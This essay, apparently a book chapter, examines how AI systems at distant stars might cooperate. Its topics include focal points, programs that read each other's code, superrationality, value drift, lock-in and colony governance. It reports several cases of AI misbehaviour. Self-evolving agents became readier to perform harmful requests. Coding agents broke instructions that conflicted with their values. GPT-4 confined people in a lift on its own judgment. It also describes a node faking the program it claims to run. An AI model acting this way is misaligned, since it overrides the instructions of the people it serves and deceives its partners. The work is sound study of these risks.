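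The language of the instructions can change how much models cooperate. In *Strategic Communication and Language Bias in Multi-Agent LLM Coordination* (Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues, 2025), agents played prisoner's dilemmas in three languages. Letting them talk first made Llama 4 more cooperative in Arabic and in most of the English games, but less cooperative in Vietnamese. An experiment that describes a model's partner in only one wording may therefore be measuring the effect of the wording rather than the model's response to its partner.

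Kundu and colleagues tested similarity in decision-making more directly. They had nine models play a one-shot prisoner's dilemma and told them how similar the other player was on a scale from 0% to 100%, taking ten samples at each score. When similarity wasn't mentioned, every model except the old GPT-4o defected essentially every time. Six models never cooperated at a score of 0% and began to cooperate every time somewhere between 60% and 80%. GPT 5.4 mini defected at every score. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated in 70% of games at a score of 80% but never at higher scores.

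The models showed little sign of solidarity in their written reasoning. They mostly discussed their own payoffs and rarely the welfare of both players. Those that cooperated tended to argue that a similar player would probably make the same choice, so cooperating was the better option.

Some models also cooperated less when the researchers described the score as a measure of difference. Three models cooperated even when told only that a score existed but was unavailable, and Gemini and Claude responded to scores that were random noise. Models that read another model's reasoning and judged the similarity themselves consistently rated it as high. An AI that accepts claims of similarity this readily would be easy to exploit, especially by a system at another star whose claims nobody nearby could check.

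Kundu and colleagues also cite an experiment by Za, Panos and Cuheln (2026) that distinguished the effect of being the same model from the effect of reasoning in the same way. Agents cooperated when they expected the other player to reach the same conclusion, and whether the other player was the same model made little difference. By that standard, a biological species that reasoned like an AI would be a better partner for it than a machine that did not.

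## Cooperation that needs no reply

An AI that knows how a distant partner reasons may be able to cooperate with it without waiting for a reply. Delay would then matter much less, because neither side would depend on an answer or on the threat of delayed punishment. The two might choose an option that stands out to both, read each other's programs in advance, or each treat its own choice as evidence of the other's.

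### Options that stand out

Schelling's standard example of a focal point is two people who have to find each other in New York City without communicating. Searching at random would be almost hopeless, but both may think to go to a famous landmark at noon. Wright (2020), in *Planck Frequencies as Schelling Points in SETI*, reports that players on an American television programme tried this in 2006 and found each other within hours, at the Empire State Building and in Times Square.

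The players knew the same landmarks, but we can be sure of very little in common with an alien species. Physics is the obvious place to look for shared knowledge. In 1900, the physicist Max Planck proposed units of measurement based only on constants of nature, which he expected to "remain meaningful for all times and also for extraterrestrial and non-human cultures". Wright derives a list of frequencies from these units by repeatedly multiplying Planck's unit of energy by the fine-structure constant, a pure number of about 1/137 that sets the strength of electric forces. The thirteenth multiplication gives orange light, and the fifteenth gives a radio frequency of 26.2 gigahertz.

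Even this recipe contains arbitrary choices. Physicists often divide Planck's constant by 2π, and a species that didn't would get a different list. So would one that used the charge of a quark instead of an electron's. Vidal and colleagues mention a simpler proposal from 1976, which multiplies hydrogen's frequency by a mathematical constant, but its author suggested three constants, π, e and the square root of 2.

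Modern receivers make guessing the frequency less important because they can check billions of frequencies at once. A telescope still has to point in some direction at some time, and astronomers have also looked for focal points in direction and timing. *A Technosignature Survey Of The Anti-Solar Point* (Gerrard and Sheikh, 2026) describes a search for signals from star systems where an observer would see the Earth cross in front of the Sun once a year. Astronomers find many planets by watching for such crossings. Aliens who found the Earth that way might time a signal to reach us at the middle of the crossing, when they are directly opposite the Sun in our sky. The survey has covered about 12% of the possible positions. It has found 25 signals that need checking, and the astronomers plan to re-observe the ten positions they came from.

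A stranger would also have to realise that it should look for a focal point. There is a little evidence, all of it from humans, that this idea occurs independently. According to *Exoplanets and SETI* (2017), at least two groups of researchers proposed it for interstellar signals, apparently without knowing of Schelling's work.

AI agents can find focal points, but they also depend on a common background. Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026), in *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, tested more than 20 models on multiple-choice questions that other researchers had asked people in Amsterdam and Nottingham. In one version of the task, each model had to choose the same answer as an unseen partner. The models were competitive with people on the Amsterdam questions but clearly worse on the Nottingham ones, where the option that stood out often depended on culture. More reasoning did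 not help. One model often wrote an elaborate argument and then chose the first option in a randomly ordered list. Models from the same family coordinated much better than mixed groups, which suggests that nodes of one lineage would coordinate better than unrelated nodes.

With a focal point, each side knows what to expect from the other, which is all a coordination game requires. This is not enough in the prisoner's dilemma, because a relay-keeper does better by defecting even when it is certain its partner will cooperate. Focal points can still help nodes that have another reason to cooperate, because a repeated game has many equilibria and the players have to settle on the same one. For example, a border halfway between two stars may stand out as the place to stop.

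### Programs that read each other

The dilemma changes if each side can see how the other will decide. Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, imagines that each player writes a program to choose on its behalf, and that a shared computer runs both. Each program can read the other's text before it chooses. Suppose both relay-keepers submit this program:

If the other program is identical to this one, cooperate. Otherwise, defect.

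The texts match, so both programs cooperate and each relay-keeper gets 3. If A submits anything else, the texts differ and B's program defects, which leaves A with 1 at most. Neither relay-keeper can gain by changing its program, so the pair is a program equilibrium. This works in a single round, with no threat of later punishment. Tennenholtz also proves that similar programs can sustain any achievable outcome in which each player gets at least what it could secure if all the others tried to minimize its payoff. In the relay game, that minimum is 1.

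This program is very fragile because it requires an exact match. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that two copies will defect against each other if one contains an extra comment, even though comments have no effect on what a program does. Two nodes of one lineage could defect against each other after a minor software update to one of them, and nodes of independent origin would have almost no chance of writing the same text.

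A program could instead run the other program to see what it does. But if the other does the same, each will simulate the other simulating it, and neither will finish. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) avoids this with a program called FairBot, which cooperates if it can prove from the other program's code that the other will cooperate with it.

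It is not obvious what two FairBots will do, since each cooperates only if it can prove that the other will. Let A be the statement that the first cooperates and B the statement that the second does. The argument then runs as follows:

1. If there is a proof of A, the second FairBot finds it and cooperates, so B is true. Likewise, if there is a proof of B, then A is true.
2. A proof of "A and B" would contain a proof of each, so both would be true. In other words, if "A and B" has a proof, then it is true.
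3. Löb's theorem, a result in logic from 1955, says that if a system of arithmetic can prove step 2 about a statement, it can also prove the statement itself.
4. "A and B" therefore has a proof. Both programs find it and cooperate.

FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it, as long as its rules of proof never prove anything false. It can also cooperate with versions of itself in other programming languages, and even with some that use different axioms. This makes it much more promising for strangers than a program that requires an exact match, though they would still need to be able to read each other's code.

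Real programs cannot search for proofs forever. In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) study programs that give up after proofs of a certain length, and they checked their results with the proof-checking software Lean. The outcome depends heavily on what a program does when its search fails. A cautious program defects unless it finds a proof that the other will cooperate, while a trusting one cooperates unless it finds a proof that the other will defect. When the two meet, the cautious program always defects and the trusting one always cooperates, so they get 5 and 0 respectively. A node that trusted strangers in this way would be easy to exploit.

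Proofs may also be impossible to find if the other program is a large neural network, whose behaviour is hard to deduce from its billions of numbers. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) proposes a program that has a small chance of cooperating unconditionally, and otherwise simulates the other program's play against it and copies the result. If that chance is 1%, two such programs would set off a chain of 99 simulations on average. The chain ends at a program that cooperates without running a simulation, and every program before it copies that choice. A player that always defected against this program would get 5 in 1% of cases and 1 in the rest, an average of 1.04, compared with the 3 it would get by cooperating.

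*Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) explains why the method fails in larger groups. If each of three programs simulates the other two, the number of simulations nearly doubles at every step and may never stop growing. The paper solves this by giving all the programs the same sequence of random numbers, so that every simulation ends at the same depth. Without a shared sequence, a more elaborate program can still sustain cooperation in some three-player games, but it cannot reach every outcome that Tennenholtz's programs can.

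Language models can already read code well enough to play such games. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, showed models 239 programs for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked whether each would cooperate throughout ten rounds with a partner that always cooperated. OpenAI's o4-mini, now an old model, answered correctly about 88% of the time, and 84% of the time after the researchers replaced the names in the code with meaningless strings. In another experiment, AI agents wrote programs to play against each other, and each agent could read its opponent's previous program before writing its next. Agents told to deceive did not score much better than their opponents.

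### Knowing which program is running

Reading another node's program helps little if that node is running a different one. Tennenholtz's shared computer runs both programs, though something else may carry out their decisions. Between stars, B has only the file A sent and A's claim to be running it. A could send a cooperative program, run one that defects, and get the payoff of 5.

Duclaux and colleagues consider a case where each player can always replace its program with one that does whatever the player wants and that the other side cannot distinguish from the original. They prove that if nobody chooses programs at random, the possible equilibrium outcomes are exactly those of the ordinary game. In the prisoner's dilemma, the only such outcome is mutual defection.

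If A's program is a genuine FairBot, B gets 3 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. If the program is a fake that always defects, B gets 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. B should therefore cooperate if it thinks the program is at least one-third likely to be genuine. But a selfish A that could never be caught would always send a fake, so B needs evidence that would be hard for A to forge.

Testing gives only weak evidence. B could send A practice problems and compare A's answers with those of the program B received, but each set would take a round trip. Duclaux and colleagues point out that tests deter cheating only if the player cannot tell them from real problems. Cryptography can show that a particular program produced a particular answer, but not that A's relay followed that answer.

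Physical control would be more convincing. The two nodes could build a station between them that ran both programs and switched both relays on or off. This would recreate Tennenholtz's shared computer, but only for equipment the station controlled. Each side would also have to inspect the station and trust it not to change. In a lineage, the builders could install the same program in every node before launch. Each node would then know what the others had started with, but could not be sure they still ran it. Any copy of a program sent later would be out of date by at least the one-way delay.

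Even partial knowledge of another system may be useful. In simulated prisoner's dilemmas, Duclaux and colleagues varied how much each program could learn about the other. When programs could learn more, more cooperation was possible in equilibrium, and more of it emerged as successful programs spread. Evidence that is hard but not impossible to fake might therefore be enough for some agreements.

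### The dilemma against a near-copy

Even if A cannot read B's program, it may know that B reasons much as it does. Suppose A and B are near-copies of one AI, and each must decide once whether to run its relay without knowing what the other has decided. Let p be the chance, in A's view, that B makes the same choice as A, whichever choice that is. A's average payoffs are then

cooperate: 3 × p + 0 × (1 − p) = 3p

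defect: 1 × p + 5 × (1 − p) = 5 − 4p

If A treats its own choice as evidence of B's, it should cooperate when 3p ≥ 5 − 4p, which simplifies to

p ≥ 5/7, or about 71%

If B has a 90% chance of making the same choice as A, A can expect 2.7 from cooperating and 1.4 from defecting. At 50%, the figures are 1.5 and 3. Some language models have shown a similar pattern in games, cooperating only when researchers gave them a high enough score for the players' similarity.

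For A to do better by cooperating, B's choice has to vary with A's, so that A's defection would be evidence that B defects too. If B cooperates 90% of the time whatever A does, A can expect 2.7 from cooperating and 4.6 from defecting.

The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter called this kind of reasoning "superrationality" in 1983. *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (Oesterheld, 2017) illustrates it with a game adapted from Hofstadter. Without consulting each other, 20 people each choose once whether to cooperate, which gives every other player $2, or defect, which gives themselves $5. If everyone cooperates, each gets $38, but if everyone defects, each gets $5. Hofstadter argued that players who all reason equally well will reach the same answer, as schoolchildren do when they work out the same sum, so each should choose the answer that would be best if everyone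 chose it.

Supporters of causal decision theory, which judges an action only by what it causes, object that A's choice has no effect on B's and that A does better by defecting whatever B does. A's cooperation might be a sign that B has cooperated too, but it leaves A worse off and changes nothing at B's star.

The usual reply is that this argument relies on outcomes that cannot happen. If A and B are exact copies in identical situations and nothing in their reasoning is random, they will either both cooperate or both defect, so A can never get the 5 that makes defecting attractive. For near-copies, that outcome is possible but unlikely.

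Causal theorists can answer that good news is not always worth pursuing. In one example, a gene gives people throat abscesses and also makes them like chewing gum, while the gum itself gives some protection against abscesses. Refusing gum might be a sign that you lack the gene, but it would only make you less safe. Oesterheld argues that the copies' case is different. The gene influences the choice from outside, whereas the copies' choices match because they result from the same reasoning. Also, if you refuse gum only because of an argument about genes, your refusal is little evidence of whether you have the craving.

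Philosophers have not settled the dispute, which is usually about a closely related puzzle called Newcomb's problem. You can take a closed box alone or take both the box and a smaller sum beside it. A very reliable predictor has already put a fortune in the box only if it expected you to leave the smaller sum. Causal decision theory recommends taking both, since your choice can't change what is in the box. Oesterheld cites a survey of professional philosophers in which about 30% would take both and 20% would take only the closed box. Specialists in decision theory were especially likely to take both.

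The dispute matters less to an AI that has not yet been copied. If it commits itself to cooperating with its future copies, that decision will cause all of them to cooperate, so even a causal decision theorist would approve. The builders of a lineage can use such a commitment to secure cooperation before launch. This does not work for nodes of independent origin, because they were never the same program.

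Distance could even help agents that reason this way. In one of Oesterheld's examples, a postal worker with an excellent record of predictions tells each player in the 20-person game that nearly all the others will defect. A player who believes this can no longer treat its own choice as evidence of what the others will do, so it defects, and the prediction comes true. Nodes at different stars that choose at the same time cannot receive such news before they decide. They might still predict each other from past behaviour, which could also lead them to defect unless they had resolved in advance to cooperate anyway.

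### Partners who can never meet

Oesterheld extends the argument to agents too far apart to ever exchange signals. If the universe is infinite or extremely large, it probably contains many agents that reason as we do but have different goals. Suppose one agent cares only about reducing suffering and lives where little suffering remains. It can do 1 more unit of good by its own standards, or help create a happy society full of art and science, which would be worth 100 units to agents elsewhere. Another agent cares only about art and lives where there is great art but terrible suffering. If each helps with what the other values, both do much better by their own standards.

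Neither AI system can find out what the other did, but if they reason alike, each can take its own generosity as evidence that the other is generous too. Researchers call this evidential cooperation in large worlds. According to *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023), evidential decision theory, functional decision theory and some variants of causal decision theory all support it. An agent may have reason to help someone who could never help it, because its choice is evidence that others, who can help it, will be generous too.

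Acausal trade is another proposal that works without messages. Each side models what the other wants and how it would respond, and rewards the other only if it predicts that the other would do its part. This resembles a program equilibrium in which the players have deduced each other's programs instead of receiving them. Agents that rely on correlated choice offer no such conditional reward and only have to believe that others reason as they do.

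Bostrom suggests that members of a cosmic host could influence one another through such models. For example, one powerful mind might want people on Earth to behave in a certain way because a second predicts their behaviour and will treat the first mind's interests accordingly. This arrangement could affect what people did only if they understood it. An agent that cannot model its trading partner accurately cannot tell whether keeping its side of the bargain would bring it anything in return, or even whether the partner exists.

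### How alike the agents must be

Correlated choice requires less detailed knowledge than acausal trade, but it needs a real link between the agents' decisions. Oesterheld accepts that most of these links would be weak. If 99.99% of agents had no link to us, that could still leave a billion that did. If our cooperation made each of them 1% more likely to cooperate, we could expect 10 million more cooperators.

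Whether those 10 million would make our own cooperation worthwhile depends on how much each does for us. Suppose every agent has a different goal and can do either 1 unit of good for its own goal or 100 for others'. If all of them cooperated and spread their help evenly, each would receive 100 units. An agent whose cooperation makes the others 1% more likely to cooperate then gains 1 unit on average and gives up 1, so it breaks even. Adding more agents doesn't change this, because each new helper also adds a goal to serve.

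Having more agents makes cooperation easier if many of them share each goal. For example, an agent that values art wherever it exists benefits from every work anyone creates. If a million agents shared each goal, every act that served it would benefit all of them, and a link of about one in a hundred million would be enough for cooperation. The link would have to be stronger if some agents were free riders, unless the cooperators could avoid helping them.

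Some agents might also be inclined to do the opposite of what we do. Oesterheld thinks they would be rare, and points out that the members of a large group cannot all be opposites of one another. If one agent always does the opposite of a second, and the second always does the opposite of a third, the first and third always do the same thing.

A network within our own galaxy would have far fewer members than an infinite universe, so it would need much stronger links between its members' choices. In a single game between two relay-keepers, the chance that both make the same choice has to be at least 5/7 for cooperation to be worthwhile. Oesterheld expects superrationality to matter little between people on Earth, who usually have better evidence about each other than their own choices provide. The same would be true of nodes that had watched each other for centuries.

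### What the others want

Cooperating agents must also know what would help one another. Oesterheld thinks we can get weak evidence about distant agents' values by studying how biological and cultural evolution shape values on Earth. This would be less informative about AIs, whose goals might reflect neither process. Some agents might care only about what happens in their own region, in which case nobody elsewhere could help them.

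Poor guesses about what others value make cooperation less worthwhile. If the agent in the last example had only a one in ten chance of guessing correctly, and its wrong guesses did nothing, its help would be worth 10 on average instead of 100. If the agents all had different goals and guessed equally badly, the link would have to be 10% instead of 1% for cooperation to be worthwhile. Oesterheld therefore recommends actions that many kinds of agents would probably welcome, such as encouraging cooperation and moral reflection.

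The agents also have to divide their efforts between different goals. Oesterheld argues that to get the full benefit, they should all weigh the goals in the same way. No agent can claim special treatment, because similar agents would then make exceptions for themselves too. But several impartial rules are possible, such as equal weight for every individual or for every civilisation. Agents that cannot communicate would have to guess which rule the others will choose, so they would still need a focal point.

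### Unlike decision theories

The link can also fail because the agents disagree about how to make decisions. *Anthropic decision theory* (2011) notes that a causal decision theorist will not cooperate with an agent that its choice cannot affect, and that it would be foolish to cooperate with a causal decision theorist in such a case. Oesterheld argues more generally that if you do something for a particular reason, you cannot infer from your choice what agents who do not care about that reason will do. For example, it would be pointless to cooperate on superrational grounds with 19 people who dismiss superrationality.

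The possible partners are therefore only those agents that find this kind of argument convincing, and nobody knows how common they are. An AI might be far more intelligent than any human and still accept causal decision theory, as many human specialists do.

Even two agents that accept the argument can reach different answers. Suppose A and B both apply the 5/7 rule, but A estimates the chance of a match at 75% and B at 70%. A cooperates, B defects, and A gets nothing. Small differences in their evidence or calculations could cause this, especially when their estimates are near the threshold.

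A lineage has the best chance of avoiding such failures. According to *Anthropic decision theory*, a common ancestor would want all its descendants to be disposed to cooperate with each other, even if none of them had a causal reason to adopt that disposition itself. The builders could act as that ancestor by giving every node the same decision procedure before launch. The nodes could then rely on each other's choices as long as they all kept reasoning the same way.

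## Keeping one lineage united

The nodes of a lineage may be identical at launch, but each then experiences different events at its own star, and their values or decision procedures can gradually diverge, which is called drift. Wright and colleagues expected distance to split any culture in this way, and AIs could be an exception only if they changed slowly.

Nodes could drift from their builders' intentions and still agree with each other, if they all drifted in the same direction at the same speed. *The Constitutional Coverage Trilemma in AI Governance* (2026) compares the oldest and newest versions in six families of AI models. In five families the newer version gave less weight to autonomy, and in five it gave more weight to equity. But the companies behind these models serve much the same public and can read each other's research. Nodes at different stars would have fewer shared influences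 to keep their changes parallel.

### How copies come to differ

Computers can detect and repair wrong bits in a file, but an AI that runs for centuries may have to summarise its memories rather than keep them all in full. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) warns that repeated summaries can gradually change what an agent has on record, such as how strongly somebody prefers something. For example, a node might shorten the rule "avoid inhabited planets except in an emergency" to "avoid inhabited planets". Checking for wrong bits would not catch this change, because both versions could be stored without errors.

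Experience can also change an agent's behaviour while the underlying model stays the same. In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested agents that wrote a short lesson after each task and looked up the three most relevant lessons before the next. All the tasks they learned from were harmless. The table shows the share of harmful web requests that three of the models then carried out.

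| Model | No stored lessons | Lessons from harmless tasks | Longer instructions instead of lessons |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37% | 51% | 38% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 17% | 22% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48% | 64% | 49% |

The last column shows that extra text alone had little effect. Zhao and colleagues think the agents became readier to act because the lessons were about how to finish a task, not when to refuse one. None of the seven models they tested returned to its starting level, and safety was still declining in runs of more than 800 steps. Memories of refusing harmful tasks helped, but they also made the agents refuse harmless ones. Two copies of one AI could therefore diverge just because one had a quiet history and the other a dangerous one. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, also found that agents could become less safe as they built up memories.

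Other evidence suggests that AI values can stay stable. In *The Failure Happens Before the Drift* (2026), researchers gave AI characters a set of values and let them talk in simulated societies. Among the characters played by GPT-4o, the most stable model, only 1.9% shifted their values by the study's strict measure. But that measure uses a character's first two conversations as its baseline, so it misses any earlier departure from the assigned values. A few conversations are also a poor guide to how values might change over thousands of years of isolation.

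A node may rewrite itself to become more capable. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey of AI systems that improve themselves, notes that an upgrade can alter the safeguards that approve the next one, so any guarantee has to be checked again after each upgrade. Theorists have shown that some idealised agents would preserve their goals under certain conditions, but it is an open question whether language models would do the same over a long series of upgrades. Even if each upgrade had only a one in 10,000 chance of changing a goal, the goal would have a 37% chance of surviving 10,000 upgrades.

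Local competition can then spread a change that began in a single copy. Suppose one copy in a million at some star stops setting aside resources for distant partners, which lets it multiply 1% faster per generation than the rest. Its descendants would make up half the population after about 1,400 generations. If each generation took a day, that would happen in less than four years, before a warning could reach the nearest star.

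Finally, nodes can come to read the same goal differently, which is a danger even for a lineage that stores its goals perfectly.

### Far coordination

"Far coordination" is a scheme for keeping a lineage's members acting consistently when they are too far apart to consult each other. It relies on a program producing the same output from the same input at any star.

Suppose a government of AIs on Earth is about to found a colony 100 light years away. It first freezes its own structure, then gives the colony the same offices and fills them with exact copies of its decision-makers. If the colony later finds microbes on a moon, its council should make the same decision Earth's council would have made with the same information, without waiting 200 years for an answer from Earth.

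The colony could instead choose its own leaders and carry simulations of Earth's leaders to consult, while Earth kept simulations of the colony's. Before launch, the two governments would have to agree on how much weight to give a simulation's advice. In case the original leaders died or lost power, the governments could also back them up frequently and write the principles behind their decisions into a constitution for successors to apply.

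Signed commitments would let outsiders deal with the lineage as one party. A digital signature is a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. If an alien node helped the colony, the colony could sign a receipt, and another member of the lineage closer to the alien could return the favour. This assumes that nobody ever learns to forge the signatures. A genuine signature also shows only who made a promise, and if the other members have drifted, they may no longer care to honour it.

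The last part of the scheme is periodic resynchronisation. Earth and the colony would make contact at agreed intervals, exchange fresh simulations, investigate any surprising differences and amend the constitution if necessary. For a colony at Alpha Centauri, this might happen every century or so. Drift could then build up only over the time since the last contact, plus the signal's travel time.

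These methods would require the lineage to give up the free development of its values and institutions, because copies and simulations stay accurate over any distance only if the originals stop changing in the respects that matter. If only its leaders stopped changing, everyone else would eventually live under rulers with outdated values. If everyone stopped changing, the lineage might be unable to correct a moral mistake. For example, a society that locked in human sacrifice to bring rain would be stuck with the practice, though it could have avoided the mistake by locking in the aim of good harvests and leaving the method open.

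A lineage that keeps changing can stay united only if its members are close enough together to resynchronise. Between galaxies, the expansion of the universe puts a hard limit on how many times they can do this. Olson calculates that the Milky Way and the nearest large galaxy outside our local group, about 6 million light years away, could exchange at most about 2,770 messages one after another before expansion cut them off. For a supercluster 230 million light years away, the limit is about 70 messages. If a civilisation spread at almost the speed of light, colonies in seven-eighths of the region it finally occupied could never signal home. By the same formula, only one colony in 27 could report its arrival and receive a reply.

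Similarity also makes the lineage vulnerable. Suppose a design has a 20% chance of containing a flaw that eventually destroys every node that uses it. The chance that six nodes with independent designs would all fail is about one in 16,000, but for six identical nodes it is 20%. Spreading out would protect identical nodes from an exploding star, but not from a flaw they all share.

A lineage could compromise by fixing a short constitution after long reflection and letting its nodes differ on whatever the constitution leaves open. Neighbouring nodes could resynchronise with each other, while distant clusters drifted apart on those matters. The lineage would have to preserve much less, but still for a very long time.

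### Whether goals could last for millions of years

*AGI and Lock-in* (2023), a Forethought report by Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, argues that if artificial general intelligence (AGI) is developed, an institution run by AGIs could preserve complex goals and pursue them faithfully for millions of years, and plausibly for trillions. They use AGI to mean AI that can do any task at least as well and as cheaply as a human. They say little about how likely anyone is to build such an institution.

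They first consider how an institution could store its founders' views. The people who wrote the Bible did not record enough of their views for us to know what they would think of a new technology. An institution could instead store a whole mind that had spent years learning exactly what its founders meant, and ask it new questions.

Redundancy would protect the stored mind from damage. If each copy of a bit had a one in 1,000 chance of flipping before the next repair, and the flips were independent, a majority vote among three copies would be wrong about three times in a million, and a vote among five about once in 100 million. Voting also works for calculations, if several machines perform each step and pass on the most common result. Keeping copies in different places would protect the mind from a local disaster, such as an earthquake or a meteor strike.

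Finnveden and colleagues accept that perfect storage does not prevent drift. An AI must learn about the world to act in it, and if its values are mixed up with its other knowledge, as human values seem to be, learning could shift them. They suggest frequently resetting AIs to a version the institution has tested thoroughly. If a job requires long experience, less experienced copies could supervise the AI that does it, test its loyalty and inspect its reasoning. For important decisions, many copies with slightly different backgrounds could vote.

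Voting among copies cancels out only random errors, not the biases they share. *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (2026) reports that three AI models readily broke instructions that conflicted with strongly held values, such as privacy, but resisted pressure to act against those values. Violations also tended to increase over time. If each copy had a 60% chance of making the same mistake, a majority of 101 copies would make it about 98% of the time, so adding voters would make the mistake more likely.

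A reset can also be incomplete. The experiments in *Layered Mutability* (2026) changed an agent's written description of itself and later restored the original, but the agent's behaviour did not return to what it had been. The 50 memories it had gathered in the meantime may have carried the change forward, although the way behaviour was measured may also explain the result. A node that wanted a complete reset would also have to give up its memories and the useful things it had learned.

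An institution could protect itself further by refusing to think about dangerous questions. Finnveden and colleagues observe that even incoherent values could survive if the institution halted progress in philosophy, and that it could then halt technological change. Such extreme stasis would require the power to stop everyone else from making progress, and their case for long-term stability assumes that the institution already has uncontested military and economic dominance.

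They consider the arguments about storage and defence solid, and the argument about faithful pursuit less certain. Setting aside encounters with aliens, they think a society could, more likely than not, stay stable for a trillion years. They argue that each space expedition could carry the same stable values and keep them on its own, with an agreed procedure for settling any differences when two branches met. If so, a lineage could stay united even if its branches never exchanged messages.

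### The file and its meaning

Error correction protects the record of a goal, but an AI still has to work out what the goal requires. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) describes a test in which GPT-4 operated a lift under Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, which forbid a robot to harm people or let them come to harm. After hearing of a deadly epidemic outside, the model locked a couple in the lift to protect them. When the researchers said that some time had passed, it eventually let them out under the same laws, because keeping them there might do more harm.

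The researchers (He and colleagues) also adapted 56 rules from the constitution that the AI company Anthropic wrote for its Claude models, and asked five other models whether responses in 1,000 real conversations complied with them. For 20 of the rules, at least one model disagreed with the rest in more than half of the conversations. For a rule about desiring only humanity's benefit, this happened in over 85% of them. The researchers could reduce the disagreement by telling all five models to interpret the rules using the same method, but some methods worked only for some rules.

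More detailed rules don't remove this difficulty. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) gave three models OpenAI's full published specification for its AIs and asked them whether particular answers complied with it. Any two models agreed only about 70% of the time, and their disagreements often arose because they interpreted the wording differently.

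These judges were different models, so exact copies would agree much more often, at least at first. But nodes that had upgraded themselves separately for 10,000 years might differ more than today's models do.

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) argues that the interpretation of a principle such as "be just" depends on culture and is likely to vary with language and era. It proposes supplementing the principles with human decisions in many specific cases. A lineage could send a casebook of these decisions with every probe. The casebook would help least with new situations unlike the recorded cases, though nodes would find these the hardest to settle.

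A stored mind could judge new cases, and a freshly started copy would have had no time to drift. It would still have to learn how the world had changed since its creation, and the way someone summarised those changes could sway its judgment. Finnveden and colleagues recommend starting many copies, presenting the evidence to each in a different order, and treating disagreement among them as a warning.

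They also suspect that, as far as communication allows, an institution with complex goals would do better with one central interpreter, because interpreters in different places might acquire slightly different values. A colony 100 light years away could not wait 200 years for each ruling, so it would have to rely on its own interpreter. The lineage would therefore lose one of the best defences against divergent interpretations in its distant colonies, which need it most.

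Agreement on every question may not be a sensible aim. According to *Living constitutions* (2026), a document fixed when an AI is trained will eventually misrepresent the society it is meant to represent, and the members of that society never fully agreed to begin with. The paper recommends constitutions that carry disagreements forward from one version to the next instead of treating them as settled. This is a reason for a lineage to share a small set of rules rather than a complete set of values.

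### Selection at the frontier

Even a small set of rules may not survive a race for new territory. In an earlier model of Hanson's, the fastest colonists take over the frontier. His 2008 chapter *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* applies the same logic to our descendants a million years from now. As long as colonists differ and pass on their differences, those who spend resources on anything but speed, including obligations to distant relatives, fall behind.

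A strong central government could prevent this if it kept every colonist's character nearly the same for the whole period. Hanson thinks the critical time begins when competitive interstellar colonisation first becomes possible. While the home system is still growing and innovating quickly, it can send better ships later to overtake anyone who breaks the rules. Once progress slows, it loses that advantage. For example, a fleet moving at 12% of the speed of light would need 50,000 years to catch a frontier 1,000 light years ahead and moving at 10%.

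The argument assumes, among other things, that technology no longer improves much and is available to nearly everyone, that invaders lose more than they gain, and that no aliens are in the way. Hanson gives at least a 5% chance that these assumptions together apply well to at least 5% of our descendants. If goals can be locked in as firmly as Finnveden and colleagues believe, there might be no differences for selection to act on. But a single faction that escaped the lock-in early and expanded faster could start the race.

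Selection would also have less influence behind the frontier, where most nodes would eventually live. A fast colonist can leave a few settlers behind without losing much speed. Hanson assumes that defenders have the advantage, so the first settlers to stay could hold their star indefinitely. Their habits would be "somewhat arbitrary" because the race hardly affects them, and some might well keep to the lineage's old rules. He also expects groups of colonists at the frontier to cooperate closely if that helps them avoid aiming for the same stars. Competition could therefore produce local alliances while destroying loyalty to the lineage as a whole.

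### Reasons to forbid colonies

A government that foresaw all this might not let anyone leave. Hanson's *The Coming Cosmic Control Conflict* predicts that within a few centuries a strong world government may be managing economic competition, population growth and changes in values. Independent colonies would threaten each of these policies because they could grow without limit, adopt other values and eventually outcompete industries at home. They would also lower the status of the people in charge.

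Colonies would be hard to control because distant colonists cannot take part in decisions without slowing everything down, and one lasting failure could undo every success. If each of 1,000 colonies had a one in 1,000 chance of breaking away and expanding without restraint, the chance that at least one would do so is 63%. Banning colonies beyond a manageable distance would be simpler, but it would leave the civilisation weak if it met an expansionist rival. Hanson estimates that such a meeting is about a billion years away, which is too far off to worry most governments.

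The essay also suggests that aliens who enforced such a ban might be behind some UFO sightings. There is no good evidence for that, and the argument about governments does not depend on it.

A government that wants to keep control might not have to give up the resources of other stars. *Governments Might Prefer Bringing Resources Back to the Solar System* proposes sending machines to collect energy and materials and return them, without founding a society that could govern itself. Transport would waste a lot of the resources, and unattended equipment would be harder to defend than a settlement. Machines that copied themselves to reach more stars could also drift, so the government would still face the risk of a single failure. The proposal is less attractive if values can be locked in, because a government could then trust colonists to use the resources as it wished.

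### An overseer on every probe

Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (August 2026) proposes requiring every probe that leaves the solar system to carry a superintelligent overseer, so that colonies can be allowed without being left ungoverned. The name comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick's "nightwatchman state", which protects people and property, enforces contracts and does nothing else. The idea appeared earlier in a space governance supplement to a scenario called *AI 2040*.

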